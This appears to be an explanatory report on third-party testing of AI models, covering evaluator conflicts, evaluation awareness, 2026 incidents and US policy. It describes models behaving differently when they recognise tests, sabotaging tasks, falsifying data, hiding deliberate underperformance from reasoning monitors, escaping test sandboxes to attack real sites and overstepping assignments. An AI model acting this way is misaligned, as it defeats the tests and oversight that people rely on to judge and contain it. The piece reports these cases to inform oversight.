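Commercial ties are easier to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. This could be much better than testing a finished model for four days. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

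But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to other companies, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluations. Accenture could therefore harm its own sales by publishing a damning report. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

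Anthropic didn't answer NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that didn't mention the potential conflict. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The company says that it paid for the work itself because it was urgent, that pooled or government money should replace its own in the long run, and that it remains responsible for its models' safety. It is also talking to METR about METR taking part using its own funding. Until there is a better source of money, Anthropic could at least publish the contract terms that determine who can end the work and who decides what the public sees.

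### When a model can recognise a test

Giving outside testers more time and independence won't help much if a model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It doesn't require consciousness or a wish to deceive. For example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

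Such behaviour can arise without anyone deliberately programming it. In one experiment, researchers tried to weed out digital organisms that reproduced quickly by checking them at particular moments. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* and use game theory to examine what a clean test record proves. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is "misaligned", meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code once in use.

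The simplest calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant sabotages a random 1% of its tasks, tests included. Its chance of passing is then

0.99^1,000 ≈ 1 in 23,000.

A sound assistant always passes, so after a clean record the company can be almost certain that it has a sound one.

But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it will behave perfectly in all 1,000 tests, just as a sound one would. The company then learns nothing from the results, and the probability would still be 50% after a million tests of the same kind.

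We can use the same numbers for an assistant that plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use. It has to choose one rate of sabotage, *q*, for both. A high rate would get it caught, and a low one would achieve little. The number of sabotaged tasks it can expect to get away with is

10,000 × *q* × (1 − *q*)^1,000,

which is highest when *q* is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, and a pass lowers the company's estimate that it is misaligned only from 50% to 27%. But the tests still limit the damage, to about 10 sabotaged tasks out of 10,000.

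If the assistant recognises 990 of the 1,000 tests, only the other 10 deter it from sabotage. Its best rate of sabotage rises to about 1 task in 11, or roughly 900 tasks in use. If it instead faced 100 tests that it couldn't recognise, it would sabotage about 100 tasks. A small number of realistic tests can therefore limit sabotage more than a large number of obvious ones.

### How often models notice

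Real models seem to lie somewhere between these cases. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Despite this difference, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra so often showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time.

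Counting such remarks is an imperfect measure, because a model may mention a test without acting on it, or recognise one without writing anything down. The second problem may be growing. OpenAI found that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol and has much more control over what it writes. When researchers told each model to do badly on a test and hide the fact, a program that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Because the researchers ordered this behaviour, the result shows only that Astra can do this, but OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing it covertly.

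The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol continue from there. Another program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A model shown a real run and a simulated Astra run mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

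Astra still showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So Astra probably behaves better than Sol on this kind of work. The comparison is more trustworthy than either model's absolute rate, and neither rate measures how the model would behave in a clinic.

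Not everyone thinks the problem is urgent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. If he is right, today's models are more likely to tailor their behaviour to pass a test than to pursue a long-term plan like the saboteur in the game. Even so, a buyer would get a misleading result from a test the model had recognised.

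### The incidents and the shelved release of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a real website where developers share AI models. According to METR's investigation in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

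Anthropic, which is known for its safety work, also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

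The incidents show that evaluating a dangerous ability can itself be a high-stakes use. A laboratory that wants to know whether an agent can hack needs an environment the agent can't escape, and someone has to test that environment first. The incidents also show that a model may mistake the real world for a test, which is another side of evaluation awareness. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their assignment. This mistake may be more dangerous than taking a test for the real world.

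The incidents show that a company can care about safety, employ many safety experts and still set up a test badly. They don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, because a company that looked less hard for problems or disclosed less would have a cleaner record, as with recalls of medical devices.

Other events of the same summer reflect well on internal testing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, OpenAI announced that after recent tests it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter safeguards. In late September it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments in internal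 tests.

The developer would not have shelved its own product if it had only wanted a favourable result. Concern for its reputation may have contributed, since another incident so soon after the Hugging Face one would have been very damaging. If so, reputation worked as economists hope, by making the company act on bad news, but the company still needed a test to discover that news. The decision also shows that one version's results prove little about the next. Astra's card, published that same month, had described Astra as much better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

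The public can't examine the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra or count the models that should have failed but didn't. An outside evaluator with the right to see both could say whether the decision reflected a dependable process or luck.

### Safety ratings of companies

Buyers who can't follow all this may turn to published ratings of AI companies. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. Its July 2025 edition graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance, information sharing and current harms. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C.

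Most of the indicators concern what a company promises, publishes or has set up, such as a safety framework or a policy on whistleblowers. These are worth knowing, and a public grade gives companies a reason to improve them. Some of the marks for current harms, however, come from tests of models. Because the overall grade already includes these test results, a study of whether grades predict how models behave would have to remove those marks first.

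The FDA's precertification pilot left open whether good processes lead to well-behaved systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment that covers both how an organisation develops a system and what the system does. They tried it on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing help, and found specific problems in both. They call it a widely accepted premise that better processes cause better results, but they don't claim to show this, and say that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

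The incidents of 2026 can't show whether safety grades predict incidents. The two companies with the highest grades both had agents that broke into real systems, but they also had some of the most capable agents and ran the riskiest tests. With only seven companies, even an ideal comparison would need a correlation of about 0.8 between the rankings by safety grade and by incident rate before chance became an unlikely explanation.

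OpenAI made both Sol and Astra, but its own results show that one did something unintended in 18.8% of the simulated office runs and the other in 3.4%. A buyer couldn't use a single grade for the company to choose between them. The grade could still help a buyer guess how the company will behave when something goes wrong, for instance whether it will report a fault promptly.

### An order, an accord and independent verification

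American policy on testing these models has developed along several lines, most of them voluntary.

| Measure | Who assesses | What they assess | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | National security agencies | Hacking ability | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company | Safety practices | No |
| California's SB 813 (September 2026) | Organisations the state approves | AI systems, under a general framework | No |
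| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | Independent auditors | Catastrophic risks from large developers | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Organisations with a federal licence | Whether large developers are reducing catastrophic risks | Yes, every six months, if passed |

Executive Order 14409 sets up secret government benchmarks for hacking ability. Developers who take part give the government access to models above a threshold for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", potentially much longer than SecureBio had. Like NIST's unpublished questions, secret benchmarks are hard for a model to memorise.

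The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on developers' money. This would take some time, though the Federation considers the burden manageable. However, these centres depend on the government and already work with the agencies whose judgements they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of developers such as OpenAI.

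The accord covers more than hacking. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge started at once, while a law might take years, but because it is voluntary, it does little about the bargaining power that left SecureBio with four days. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

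Independent verification organisations are one way to provide outside testing. A public body would license expert evaluators, who would check systems against set requirements. California has created a process for approving these organisations but doesn't require anyone to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five. Illinois will make audits compulsory starting in 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think that most of these laws and bills are too narrow, because they focus on catastrophic risks from a few big developers and largely ignore the clinic or employer that uses a model. An evaluator might confirm that a model won't help to build a weapon, while nobody checks whether it rejects good job applicants. Where the possible harm is serious, Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover uses as well as models, and to continue after launch. They also want the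 people who pay for an evaluation to be separate from those who carry it out. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from such rules, but the gap they describe is real.

The main objections to outside testing are cost and a shortage of evaluators. A few dozen organisations can't inspect every hospital's chatbot. A licence could also give official approval to a weak test. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses don't need an outside evaluator, because a developer's own tests or existing rules for the industry may be enough.

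Even compulsory audits will struggle to keep up with how quickly AI products change. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and had added two more models and a new kind of agent to its system card by the end of the month. A yearly audit could check how the company decides what to test and whether it follows its own rules, but it could not cover every product. Evaluators would also need the right to return whenever a new version might change the result.
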